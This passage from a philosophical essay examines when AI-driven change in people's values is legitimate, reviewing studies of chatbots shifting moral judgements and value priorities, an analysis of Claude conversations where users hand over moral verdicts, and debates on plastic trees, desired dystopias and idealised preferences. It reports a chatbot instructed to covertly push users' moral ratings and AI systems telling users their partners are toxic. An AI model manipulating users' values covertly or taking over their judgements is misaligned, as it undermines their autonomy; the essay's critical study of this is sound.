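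Speed alone seems a poor sign that a change of values was illegitimate. A religious conversion can reverse someone's values in an afternoon, as when a sculpture converts Pettigrew's Brenda, and a cap on the speed of change would forbid an AI system to cause this. Two people might join the same faith in different ways. One is overwhelmed in a museum and then spends a year reading critics and talking to former believers. The other spends ten days at a retreat where the organisers take her phone and keep her awake, then signs over her savings. The first conversion was faster, but that convert had time to reconsider. Christman's second condition counts against the second conversion because exhaustion inhibits reflection.

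A chatbot can worsen a user's factual errors while saying only true things. Suppose human ministers ran 50 projects, of which 10 failed, and a user believes that about 25% failed. A chatbot accurately describes the 10 failures in detail but never mentions the other 40 projects, and she comes to believe that 60% failed. Her error has grown from 5 percentage points to 40. Kanwal and Tran's "epistemic integrity" constraint would forbid this, because it rules out systems expected to worsen factual errors that shape preferences.

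A second chatbot gives her the correct figure and still changes her values. It has learned that she responds to stories about tired nurses, and it tells her a true one every evening for a year. She has no false beliefs about the ministries, so the change meets the epistemic constraint, but it fails Colburn's proposed test if she doesn't know that the chatbot chose the stories to change her mind. The company could tell her its aim and method and let her switch to a chatbot without that aim. If she kept using the first one and still changed her mind, the case for calling the change legitimate would be much stronger, though less so if she had come to depend on the chatbot for companionship.

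A generation raised by AI tutors would have no earlier adult values for the tutors to overwrite. The philosopher Michael McKenna argues that a child's starting values are "just dumb luck", so how she acquired them doesn't affect whether she is slightly responsible for her first moral acts. Mele disagrees. He imagines manipulators replacing a nice boy's values overnight with a rascal's. The boy wasn't yet morally responsible for anything, but he had a little control over what he valued because he had learned from the consequences of his behaviour and adjusted it. Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame him for being nasty the next morning.

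AI tutors that shaped children through years of conversation and practice would be more like ordinary teachers than like Mickey's manipulators. But they could be more uniform than human teachers. A child with thirty human teachers meets thirty sets of opinions, and a child in another town meets thirty others. If one system taught every child in the country, its mistakes would reach all of them, and few people would have the different upbringing needed to notice. Comparing the system with an average human tutor, as Kanwal and Tran suggest, might not reveal this problem, because the system's average opinion could match the human teachers' exactly. The children's values would have a better claim to legitimacy if the children also learned from people who disagreed with the AI tutors and could choose to study without the tutors.

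### Values have causes that nobody chose

A sceptic can deny any deep difference between Daniel and Elsa. Daniel didn't choose to be curious, and he might never have listened to jazz if he had met a different friend. If we trace any change of values back far enough, we reach genes, parents and luck.

The best reply is that legitimacy doesn't require people to have chosen the causes of their values. Mele's condition requires the absence of a certain kind of history, so it doesn't lead to an endless search for an earlier choice. Daniel and Elsa both began with abilities they hadn't chosen. Daniel used his to decide whether to keep listening, while the cult set out to disable Elsa's. A doctor can likewise tell a healthy heart from a damaged one, although no patient chose either.

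This reply is less convincing for very young children, who have few such abilities. For them, the distinction must depend largely on which abilities their upbringing develops, and people will disagree about some of those. A religious parent and a secular one might both want a child who can think for herself but differ on whether daily prayer helps.

### The change may alter the judge

Suppose historians show the citizens of year thirty records of the ministry's payments to television writers. Most of them don't mind and say the ministry did them a favour. Their answer might be sound, or they might not mind because of the programmes they watched.

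Christman saw this problem in other theories. The philosopher Robert Young had suggested that a desire is autonomous if a person still identifies with it after learning where it came from. Christman replied that, after sufficiently fierce conditioning, a person could still identify with the desire despite knowing its origin. He also pointed out that asking whether a desire fits the rest of someone's life doesn't help, because manipulators can shape the whole life to fit together. Weimer adds that manipulators can leave a victim's ability to reflect intact and place the new values at the centre of her identity, so that she uses them to judge everything else and seldom questions them.

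The best reply is to avoid relying on the changed person's verdict alone. Some evidence doesn't depend on anyone's attitude, such as whether the ministry hid the payments, punished critics or kept people from leaving. It also helps to ask people, before their values change, which methods of persuasion they accept. In year one, citizens who disagreed about AI government might still have agreed that open debate was acceptable and that secret payments weren't. People can agree on methods more easily than on results, and their agreement gives later investigators a standard that the programmes didn't shape.

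The earlier standard, Christman's test, also needs correcting. A slaveholder who foresaw that an abolitionist pamphlet would turn him against slavery would have resisted the process, so by this test his new opposition might not count as his own. That seems wrong, because he would have objected to the change in his views, not to how the pamphlet persuaded him. We should therefore count only objections to the method, but these can be hard to separate from objections to the outcome. If he said that letting enslaved people testify was itself an improper way to settle the matter, we would again need a moral judgement of our own to overrule him.

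### A fair process with no way back

Mele's example of Alice shows that a person can acquire a desire autonomously but later no longer possess it autonomously. Alice is an addiction specialist who decides, after careful reflection, to become addicted to heroin so that she can study the experience. Later she learns that the experiment is more dangerous than she thought and judges that she should end it, but she can't get rid of her desire for heroin.

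Weimer adds a character called Beth, who has the willpower to quit but whose addiction prevents her from thinking rationally about whether she should. He concludes that autonomy requires the ability both to recognise when new evidence calls for a change and to make that change. He adapts this partly from Richard Arneson, who says that an autonomous person must remain disposed to review her plan of life if disturbing or unexpected evidence turns up.

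People with firm convictions can meet this requirement. Luther could not abandon his views, but he reportedly said he would retract them if Scripture or clear reason convinced him. Weimer thinks we might doubt that his convictions were still autonomous if he had been shown reliable evidence that a translator had forged the passages he relied on and had been unable even to consider it.

The best reply to cases like Alice's is therefore that a change of values, even if it began fairly, stays legitimate only while the people who underwent it can still review it and act on their conclusions. This is demanding, and Ammann accepts that a focus on legitimacy has drawbacks. Her criterion would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could somehow back out.

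The requirement still allows some changes that nobody will reverse. Suppose the citizens of year thirty came to their views through open debate, keep good records, read hostile audits and could restore human government within a year. They no longer value self-government for its own sake, so they would have no reason to restore it on that ground. Their change of values could meet every condition and still be permanent in practice. A surviving citizen who had voted to keep human government in year one could say that the country had lost something precious, but she would have no complaint about how people's values had changed.

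## Evidence that AI systems change people's values

The tests of legitimacy matter in practice only if AI systems change what people value, and researchers have only recently begun to measure this. To be relevant to the case of the invented country, a study would have to show whether people's values changed or only their opinions on a particular matter, whether the change lasted, whether people noticed it, and whether they approved of it.

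Most earlier experiments measured factual beliefs or opinions, which can change while a person's values stay the same. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. It also cites Williams-Ceci and co-authors (2026), who found that biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even when the researchers had warned them about the bias.

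### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

Teng and colleagues tried to change moral judgements. They asked 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong to rate eight short descriptions of bad behaviour from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After rating each description, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the description again.

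For four of the descriptions, the chatbot discussed the behaviour with the participant and tried to change their rating. If the first rating was above 5, it argued for leniency, for instance by bringing up the person's motives or the pressure they were under. If the rating was below 5, it argued for strictness, for instance by bringing up harm the person could have foreseen. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. It was instructed not to reveal which way it was pushing. For the other four descriptions, a second chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight descriptions again.

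| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated topic | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

These averages come from the 26 people whom the chatbot pushed in both directions. Among all 47, the ratings it tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98 just after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later. According to the paper's abstract, the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the ratings did not change significantly in that time, whether the chatbot had tried to raise or lower them.

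The sample is small, and a lasting effect is hard to establish because the direction in which the chatbot pushed depended on the participant's starting rating. Suppose a participant would usually rate the teacher's behaviour 6, but gives it 8 today because she has just remembered a cruel teacher of her own. When she rates it again in two weeks, her answer will probably be nearer 6 even if she never speaks to a chatbot. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It lowers high ratings and raises low ones, which is also what the chatbot was meant to do.

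To check for this, Teng and colleagues looked separately at undiscussed descriptions that started above 5 and below 5. Ratings of these descriptions did not change significantly during the five minutes of conversation, while the ratings the chatbot had argued about did, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, however, the undiscussed ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly (p = .005), while the ones the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. They treat this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the difference in how far the two sets had fallen also shrank, and the paper reports no test of whether their total change over the two weeks still differed.

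The paper's other main measure has the same weakness. It tracks how far ratings moved in the chatbot's direction, as a share of the starting rating. After two weeks it averaged 0.158 for the persuasive conversations and 0.030 for the unrelated ones. In the persuasive conversations, a drift towards the middle counts as persuasion whether the starting rating was high or low, but in the unrelated ones, upward and downward drifts have opposite signs and partly cancel out. Regression to the mean could therefore produce some of the difference.

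It is also unclear whether anyone's values changed. A participant who came to think that the manager was under pressure from his family might judge him less harshly but still care about fairness as much as before. If she cared less about fairness, she should also be more lenient towards other unfair behaviour, but participants only rated descriptions they had already seen. They also rated how severely each person should be punished, with inconsistent results. The overall effect on these ratings had disappeared after two weeks, although by then they had risen where the chatbot had argued for strictness.

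Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the influence from weak evidence, which is that participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. A person can notice that a chatbot is arguing for leniency and still find it no more convincing than one that chats about dogs. It would have been better to ask participants whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds and, once they knew that it had, whether they were content with their new ratings. The paper doesn't report asking either question.

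The paper also suggests that persuasion by chatbots may last longer than persuasion by people, since Huang, Kendrick and Yu (2014) found that conformity to others' opinions fades within about three days. But the Hong Kong experiment included no human persuaders for comparison, and a five-minute discussion with either a person or a chatbot may stay in someone's mind longer than learning that others disagree.

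### A shift without persuasion

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values more directly and did not instruct the AI systems to push people's values in any particular direction. In the preregistered study, 200 American adults read three real dilemmas from people seeking advice, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes the city they live in now. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and completed part of a standard questionnaire about values.

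The questionnaire describes people who care about different things, and respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues used the answers to calculate how much weight each participant gave to personal concerns, such as success and independence, compared with social ones, such as tradition and the welfare of others. They subtracted each participant's average rating to correct for any general habit of giving high or low answers.

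Only the second dilemma involved AI. A quarter of the participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. The rest discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed these models to help the participant think, without recommending an action or advocating any values.

Compared with the group that read the fixed text, participants' priorities moved towards personal concerns by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini (effect sizes of 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). On average, participants gave slightly more weight to social concerns before and slightly more to personal ones afterwards. Most of the change came from higher ratings for personal success and status, and participants did not report caring much less about others.

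Participants then advised on the third dilemma without AI, and the three conversation groups no longer differed detectably from the group that had read the fixed text. This task typically took about six minutes, including the questionnaire. The gap narrowed partly because the fixed-text group's priorities had kept drifting towards personal concerns, which accounted for roughly a third of the change.

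Rahman and colleagues compare this to a magnet briefly deflecting a compass. In their view, a person has a lasting hierarchy of values, which usually changes over years, but the situation affects which values are active during a particular decision. The conversations seem to have affected only which values were active. Even a brief shift could have lasting consequences, because someone who accepts the job during those ten minutes may spend years in the new city and come to value the life she finds there.

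The study doesn't show that the shift was specific to AI. Talking to a model took nearly four minutes longer than reading the text, so the extra time spent thinking may have caused the shift. Talking the dilemma over with a friend might also have moved participants in the same direction.

Participants rated the AI systems favourably for likeability, intelligence, trustworthiness and other qualities, but these ratings did not predict whose priorities had changed. People who read the fixed text gave similar ratings. A company that monitored only customer satisfaction would have missed the shift. The ratings also don't show whether participants approved of the shift, because participants were judging the AI, not the change in themselves. The researchers explained the purpose of the study only at the end.

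People's value priorities can stay changed for longer when someone deliberately tries to change them. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 such experiments, which found small to medium effects. They also cite a study by Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014), in which a 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others still had an effect four weeks later. A chatbot built for the same purpose might have a similar effect, but Rahman and colleagues' study of thinking partners did not test this.

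### Moral judgements in ordinary conversations

Neither experiment shows how often people let AI systems make moral judgements for them in ordinary life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models classify the conversations and summarise the patterns. In a check on 50 conversations, the main classification model's severity ratings matched a human's about 74% of the time and were within one level on a four-level scale about 96% of the time.

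One pattern the researchers looked for was "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when a user hands over moral judgements to the AI, so that its values could override the user's own. In severe cases the user does this systematically, for instance by telling the AI that she trusts only its ethical guidance. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases. At 100 million conversations a day, the paper's illustrative figure, that would be at least 10,000 severe cases a day. The researchers also looked for similar risks to people's beliefs and actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

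In one common pattern, a user described trouble with her partner and asked whether she was in the wrong, and Claude called the partner toxic or manipulative and told her to leave. Users rarely pushed back against such verdicts. But a person can let an AI make a judgement for her without changing her values. She may always have thought that manipulation was unforgivable, and only want to know whether her partner's behaviour counts as manipulation.

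Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that these risks had led to actual distortion. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgements. This null result is weak evidence about how often people's values changed, because the method detects a distorted value judgement only if the user recognises the harm in the same conversation, for example by expressing regret. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and compare users who don't recognise the harm to people who lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later.

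Suppose an AI system gradually persuades 1,000 users to care less about their old friends. If 900 are glad of the change, 100 regret it and 5 of those 100 say so in the conversation, the method would find 5 cases. If nobody regretted the change, the method would find none. The method therefore can't count changes that people endorse, which is the kind that occurs in the invented country.

The researchers could identify distorted beliefs even when users expressed no regret. For example, they could count users who adopted a conspiracy theory and acted on it, even though most of these users went on believing it. A researcher can check a belief against the facts regardless of what the believer thinks, but there is no equally uncontroversial standard for values. If the researchers had known what users valued beforehand, they could at least have detected value changes that users welcomed, but they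 would still have had to decide which of those changes were distortions.

The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received more approval than average, so many people apparently like an AI system that judges for them, at least at the time. Conversations flagged for an actual distortion of value judgement received less approval than average, which is unsurprising because regret is one of the signs used to identify them. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not determine why, though a change in which users leave ratings may partly explain it.

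Training models on such ratings could reward them for taking over people's judgements. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which developers use in training chatbots to predict which answers people will prefer. They used it to choose among Claude's answers to 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit this behaviour. Choosing this way did not substantially change the share of answers that took over people's judgements.

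### Preference inversion

People might also come to prefer dependence on AI without anyone persuading them. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, suggest that people who delegate a task to AI lose practice at it, and that beyond some threshold it becomes much harder for them to take the task back. In advanced cases, they experience their dependence as a preference. The paper calls this state preference inversion, and says that it exists only when three conditions hold together:

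- the person prefers to go on delegating the task;
- she can no longer do it unaided to the required standard;
- she discounts or denies the loss.

An accountant is not in this state if she prefers software but could still do the accounts by hand, or if she has lost the skill but accurately recognises what she has given up. Margondai and colleagues would call both cases rational delegation.

Preference inversion is a hypothesis, and the paper reports no new data. It does cite evidence that people lose skills, including an observational study by Budzyń and co-authors (2025). The study found that after several months of routine AI assistance, doctors detected fewer adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in colonoscopies they performed without AI. It did not show that the doctors came to prefer relying on AI or denied that they had lost anything.

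Margondai and colleagues propose a test of the threshold. If they are right, a person's unaided performance will hold up fairly well until she has delegated a certain amount and then fall sharply, whereas it should decline gradually if skills simply fade with disuse. Researchers would have to follow individuals, because group averages can hide sudden drops. If ten doctors each lost a skill suddenly, but in different years, their average performance would decline steadily. Even if researchers found sudden drops, they would still have to ask people about their preferences over time to learn whether those people had come to prefer dependence.

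The third condition is the hardest to apply. Researchers can detect denial by comparing how well a person thinks she would do unaided with how well she actually does. But a citizen in year thirty of the invented country might know she can't judge a hospital budget and think it doesn't matter. Whether she is delegating rationally or discounting a serious loss depends on how much that ability is worth.

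### From weeks to decades

These studies neither show nor rule out that AI has lastingly changed the values of a society. Teng and colleagues followed people for at most 16 days, while the change in the invented country took thirty years. Small shifts might add up over thousands of conversations, or they might fade after each one.

Suppose each conversation moves a person's priorities by 0.4 points, about as much as in the study by Rahman and colleagues, and a fraction r of any accumulated shift remains when the next conversation begins. After many conversations, the shift that is still present just before each new one approaches

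0.4r / (1 − r).

If a tenth remains each time, the lasting shift is about 0.04 points. If half remains, it is 0.4 points, and if four fifths remains, it is 1.6 points, which would be very large on a six-point scale. The long-run effect depends heavily on r, which nobody has measured over days or months of ordinary use. The formula also assumes that every conversation pushes equally hard in the same direction, but people may respond less to a chatbot as they get used to it.

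The shifts also differed in direction. The Hong Kong chatbot lowered high ratings and raised low ones, so if everyone used one like it, people might disagree less, but the national average might hardly change. In the American study, three companies' systems moved people in nearly the same direction, which could shift a national average if the effect lasted. Rahman and colleagues found no sign that participants' priorities converged on a common ranking, but they had only 50 people in each group and could have missed a modest effect.

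Both experiments tested adults, so they could not measure change through generational replacement. To measure it, researchers would have to follow two similar groups of children into adulthood, one that uses AI tutors or companions and one that does not.

If a national survey found different values after ten years of widespread AI use, it would be hard to say how much AI had contributed, since prosperity, politics and ageing also change what people want. Researchers could pay randomly chosen people to avoid AI for a year and compare them with people who kept using it. But those who avoided it would still be exposed to AI's influence through their friends, the news and the proposals they voted on. If AI had changed the values of both groups, the comparison would underestimate its effect.

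## Judging a future that everyone living in it wants

Even if researchers knew exactly how AI had changed a country's values, they would still need a standard for judging whether the change was for the worse. Even unanimous approval from later citizens can't settle that question, because the change produced that approval. Lawyers and philosophers argued about a similar problem in the early 1970s, in a debate about plastic trees.

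### What is wrong with plastic trees

In *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees* (1974), the legal scholar Laurence Tribe describes how Los Angeles County put more than 900 plastic trees and shrubs along the middle of a boulevard. A new culvert had left only 11 to 18 inches of soil there, too little for living trees. Vandals tore down some of the plastic ones, and the county stopped installing them.

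Martin Krieger defended artificial substitutes for natural environments in *What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?* (1973). He argued that people learn to want rare environments, partly from advertising, so governments could use the same methods to teach them to want environments that are cheap to provide. He compared an artificial landscape to a forged painting, and thought it snobbish to insist on the original if the forgery gives viewers the same experience except that they know it is forged. Krieger argued elsewhere that federal environmental policy made the rich richer and the poor poorer. A planner who agreed with him might prefer an artificial park near a poor district to a distant wilderness that few of its residents could afford to visit.

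Tribe objected to the assumption that satisfying individual wants is the only measure of a good policy. On that assumption, once people learn to like plastic trees as much as real ones, nobody has a reason to pay for real ones. But in that case the policy helped create the wants that analysts use to judge it. Tribe compares analysts who overlook this to a marksman who fires at a moving target without noticing that it is attached to his own arm.

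Tribe also thought that describing an obligation as a want could weaken it. Suppose a woman feels obliged to protect a wilderness from strip mining. To win her case, she argues that hikers would enjoy the area less and that future generations would miss the wildlife. Her argument treats the wilderness as one source of satisfaction among others, so an economist can compare its dollar value with that of the coal underneath. Tribe expected people who argued this way for long enough to lose their original sense of obligation. This psychological prediction is plausible, but he gives no data to support it.

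Tribe proposed that the law should recognise rights in natural objects. Sagoff (1974), in *On Preserving the Natural Environment*, replied that this would not save the wilderness if the rights rested on what natural objects supposedly want. He suggested that a deer might prefer a warm kennel to a winter in the forest, and that Mineral King, a Californian valley where Disney hoped to build a ski resort, might welcome the resort after doing nothing for a billion years. Tribe quotes this joke in a later version of his essay and agrees that adding the wants of animals and valleys would not be enough.

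Sagoff also rejected the usual argument that nature should be protected for its benefits, and treated Krieger's article as showing where that argument leads. He based his own case on what natural places express. If you kept letters that show the kindness of someone you love, then threw them out without a second thought, this would suggest that you no longer valued kindness or no longer saw it in the letters. He argued that Americans had learned to see freedom and courage in their forests and wildlife, so they had an obligation to protect the forests and wildlife as long as they respected those qualities.

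This gives Krieger's contemporaries a reason not to replace the forests, but it may not give their descendants a reason to restore them. Sagoff accepts that a society might come to find freedom in cars and washing machines, and says the meaning of freedom would then have changed. People who no longer respected what the forests once expressed would not have the obligation he describes.

The political philosopher Brian Barry imagined future people who enjoy walking on artificial turf among plastic trees while electronic birds sing overhead. Barry wrote that we cannot help believing "something horrible" would have happened to them if they did not miss real grass, trees and birds. He objects to what has become of the people, so his objection would still apply if the plastic trees were perfect copies.

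Barry (1997), in *Sustainability and intergenerational justice*, argued that each generation should pass on an equal opportunity to live a good life, not just equal satisfaction, because people's wants can adapt to a damaged environment. *Brian Barry, Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, a set of lecture notes on his argument, adds that future people might also have perverse wants, which we would have no duty to help them satisfy. Barry says we cannot help believing that something horrible would have happened to people who were content among plastic trees. But our inability to believe otherwise is a fact about us, and those people might be equally unable to believe that anything horrible had happened.

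### Three kinds of dystopia

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by which he means the possible futures that remain open to it. Extinction is one example. Another is an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but can never escape from a terrible or greatly diminished condition. Ord divides these dystopias by who wants them:

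- In an undesired dystopia, almost nobody wants the world they live in, but they cannot coordinate to change it. Competition might force everyone to lower their standards, for example.
- In an enforced dystopia, a small group wants the world as it is and imposes it on everyone else, as a global totalitarian government might.
- In a desired dystopia, most or all people want their world, but they are misguided, and it falls far short of what they could have achieved.

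Ord's examples of desired dystopias include a world that never recognises some serious injustice, a world that permanently adopts a single fundamentalist religion, and a world where people replace themselves with machines that turn out to be unable to feel.

A desired dystopia counts as an existential catastrophe because Ord's definition compares the future people get with the futures they could have had. Suppose the best future open to humanity is worth 100, and people settle permanently for one worth 5. Humanity has lost 95, even if 99% of them say they are delighted. Their delight also makes the loss more likely to be permanent. People in an undesired dystopia may keep looking for a way out, and the rulers of an enforced one have to keep suppressing rebellions, but few people would try to leave a desired one.

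The invented country need not be a desired dystopia. Other countries might keep human government, and its citizens might still make discoveries, correct injustices and live well. To call it an existential catastrophe, someone would have to show that the whole world was likely to follow it permanently, and that giving up self-government destroyed most of what humanity could have achieved. Showing the second requires a way to measure a future's value other than asking the people in it, and Ord's classification does not supply one.

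### *Brave New World*

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) is the usual example of a world that is wrong although its people are happy. Its government, the World State, grows embryos in bottles and stunts those meant for the lower castes. It trains children in their sleep to be glad of their caste, and it supplies adults with a pleasant drug called soma. Mustapha Mond, one of the Controllers who run the state, says its citizens "get what they want, and they never want what they can't get."

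Mond has a better defence than most tyrants because he knows Shakespeare and gave up a career in physics, so he understands what he keeps from others. He thinks peace and contentment are worth the loss. He also cites an experiment in which the Controllers let 22,000 members of the highest caste govern Cyprus. Within six years they were fighting a civil war, and after 19,000 had died, the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. But their failure shows that the World State, which had raised them to live under its own system, had left them unprepared to govern themselves.

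*Brave New World* is an imperfect test of whether we can condemn a world that everyone in it wants. A few of its characters are unhappy, and its stunted embryos and sleep training would fail almost any standard of legitimate value change. Nick Bostrom, in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), describes the novel's subject as the deliberate use of technology to cripple people's moral and intellectual capacities. A reader can object to that without deciding how much happiness is worth compared with art or truth.

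A cleaner test would remove these features. Suppose nobody harms the embryos, there are no castes, and children learn from teachers who disagree. After a century of open debate, people gradually lose interest in art, science, deep love and politics, and everyone prefers soma and light entertainment. Some readers will no longer object, which suggests their complaint was about the conditioning. Others will still think something has gone badly wrong, and they need a standard that applies to the result itself.

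### Value that does not depend on what anyone wants

By one standard, some things are good whether or not anyone wants them. Barry (1999) quotes a case from the philosopher G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore compared two worlds that nobody will ever see, one full of mountains, rivers and sunsets in the most beautiful combination possible, and the other a heap of filth. He thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. He was replying to Henry Sidgwick, who thought nobody would consider it rational to aim at beauty in nature unless someone might contemplate it.

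If Moore is right, everyone alive can be mistaken about the value of their world. The people among the plastic trees could be missing something important even if no argument would persuade them of it. Moore's view would also explain how a whole society can make moral progress, since it could discover that it had been wrong about what is valuable.

Moore's case supports a weaker conclusion than critics of plastic trees need. He thought that beauty nobody experiences has almost no value compared with the enjoyment of beauty, and the people in Barry's example do enjoy their surroundings. A critic would have to argue that their enjoyment is worth less because its object is artificial. This is easier to argue if the people mistake the birds for living animals, because false beliefs may make an experience less valuable. But they could know that the birds are electronic.

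The standard is also hard to apply because, as with the realist's answer to the dilemma about irreversible loss, each generation could claim that what it values is good in itself. Mond could say the same of stability. Those who accept the standard therefore need reasons for their list of goods beyond their own generation's convictions.

### Keeping ways of life possible

Clark, who used the example of a shrinking forest to show how a society can lose something through a series of votes, looks for a standard that does not rank ways of life. She calls Barry's case the Horrible World and removes the easy objections to it by assuming that technology meets everyone's biological needs, institutions are otherwise just, and people have an adequate choice of other pursuits. She then asks whether leaving this world to future people would still be unjust.

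Many liberal philosophers seem unable to say that it would. John Rawls held that a just state should be neutral between people's ideas of a good life and distribute things that are useful for almost any plan, such as income and basic liberties. Forests, like basketballs, seem not to qualify, because some people have no use for them. Rawls also required each generation to save enough for the next to maintain just institutions, but the Horrible World has just institutions. Other theorists would give each generation a fair share of the Earth's capacity to produce resources and absorb waste, but a generation could stay within its share and still destroy every forest.

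Another approach is to require that future people have enough options. *Should Future Generations be Content with Plastic Trees and Singing Electronic Birds?* (2016) discusses Barry's example alongside Joseph Raz's view that autonomy requires an adequate range of options. Clark notes that it is difficult to explain in a principled way why the options in the Horrible World are inadequate and ours are not. After all, nobody today can make a living as a samurai, and few people think this is an injustice.

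Clark answers by distinguishing ways of life that have become unpopular from those that have become impossible. Someone who admires the samurai can still make a sword and try to persuade others to join her, even if she has little success, but no one can watch birds after they have all died out. Clark argues that a generation that destroys what a way of life physically requires has decided in advance how later people may live, which neutrality was supposed to prevent. She concludes that justice requires us to keep ways of life possible for people who do or might value them.

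Even a unanimous vote would not excuse destroying a unique wilderness. Later generations could reverse a unanimous decision to spend the money for space exploration on basketball courts, but they could not get back a wilderness that had been built over. Clark says that the duty to keep ways of life possible is owed to everyone who will ever live, so the present generation cannot waive it for the rest.

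The standard depends heavily on how narrowly we describe a way of life. Almost nothing we do could make "being outside" impossible, but the duty would be absurdly demanding if it covered skiing on real snow at one particular resort. Clark thinks the right description lies somewhere in between but does not say where. She also acknowledges that someone might accept virtual birds as a substitute or devote their life to bringing back extinct species.

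Clark's standard gives a reason to condemn the Horrible World even if its people would be no happier among real trees. Its implications for the invented country are less clear. Self-government needs laws, buildings and trained people, which later citizens could replace, much as a samurai enthusiast can make a sword. It also needs other citizens who want to take part, but Clark does not think people have a right to have others share what they value. If AI government has merely made self-government unpopular, the standard gives no reason to call the change unjust. It would give one if the country had destroyed something irreplaceable that self-government needs.

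*Brave New World* shows that keeping physical resources is not enough. The World State could print millions of copies of Shakespeare, but its citizens would have little use for them because their upbringing has left them barely able to understand the plays. Clark relies on the liberal idea that people should be able to form and revise their own view of what is valuable, so she could object to this upbringing as well as to the destruction of forests. But her standard would give no grounds for condemning a version of the story in which the books, laboratories and abilities all remained and people simply preferred soma.

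### What people would want on reflection

A judgment about people's lives may seem too remote from them if it could never matter to them. The philosopher Peter Railton argued in *Facts and Values* (1986) that what is good for a person must be something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware of the facts. On this view, people who are content to live among plastic trees are wrong to be content if they would miss real trees after learning more and thinking clearly.

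The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky based a proposed goal for a very powerful AI system on a similar idea. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he considers someone who asks for box A because she thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving her box A would not give her what she wants. Yudkowsky proposed that the system should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The system should act where these extrapolated wishes agree and leave people alone where they do not. He also thought preventing something should require less agreement than bringing it about.

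By this standard, we could condemn a world that everyone in it likes. A member of the lowest caste in *Brave New World* might object strongly if she understood what the World State had done to her as an embryo. It is harder to judge her case by asking what sort of person she wishes she were, because the World State trained her to be glad she is not clever. An extrapolation that starts from that wish might preserve some of the damage it was meant to correct.

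Joe Carlsmith raises a more general objection in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). We could idealise a person in many ways, such as by giving her more information, more time, different arguments, or the same arguments in a different order, and each version of her might come to want something different. We would need a further standard to say which version has authority. Different people might also reach different conclusions from the same evidence because they began with different values. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Carlsmith considers whether people's values might diverge from one another on reflection, much as some researchers fear that an AI system's values would diverge from ours.

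People who know all the facts could still disagree, as an invented example shows. Suppose human government provides 9 units of self-government and 4 of comfort, while AI government provides 2 and 9. Citizens in year one give self-government a weight of 7 and comfort a weight of 3, and citizens in year thirty reverse these weights. The weighted totals favor human government in year one (75 to 41) and AI government in year thirty (69 to 55).

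| Whose weights | Human government | AI government |
|---|---|---|
| Year one | 7 × 9 + 3 × 4 = 75 | 7 × 2 + 3 × 9 = 41 |
| Year thirty | 3 × 9 + 7 × 4 = 55 | 3 × 2 + 7 × 9 = 69 |

Suppose the citizens of year thirty mistakenly believed that human government would provide only 1 unit of comfort. They would score it at 34. Learning the truth would raise that score to 55 and cut AI government's lead from 35 points to 14, but they would still prefer AI government. Reflection would reverse their verdict only if it also changed their weights. If the two weights always add up to 10, their weight on self-government would have to be above about 4.2. Nobody knows whether careful reflection would raise it that far, or whether it would lead the citizens of year one to care less about self-government than they do.

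Supporters of idealised judgement can reply that people's values probably overlap more than these examples suggest, and that reflection could still expose many errors. If every reasonable version of the later citizens would object to their world, the case against it would be strong. If they disagree, Yudkowsky's proposal would have the AI system leave the matter to people. This is a sensible limit on a powerful system, but it doesn't settle the dispute between year one and year thirty. Carlsmith thinks people may eventually have to choose which version of themselves to trust, though he does not conclude that idealisation is useless.

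### A loss that nobody minds

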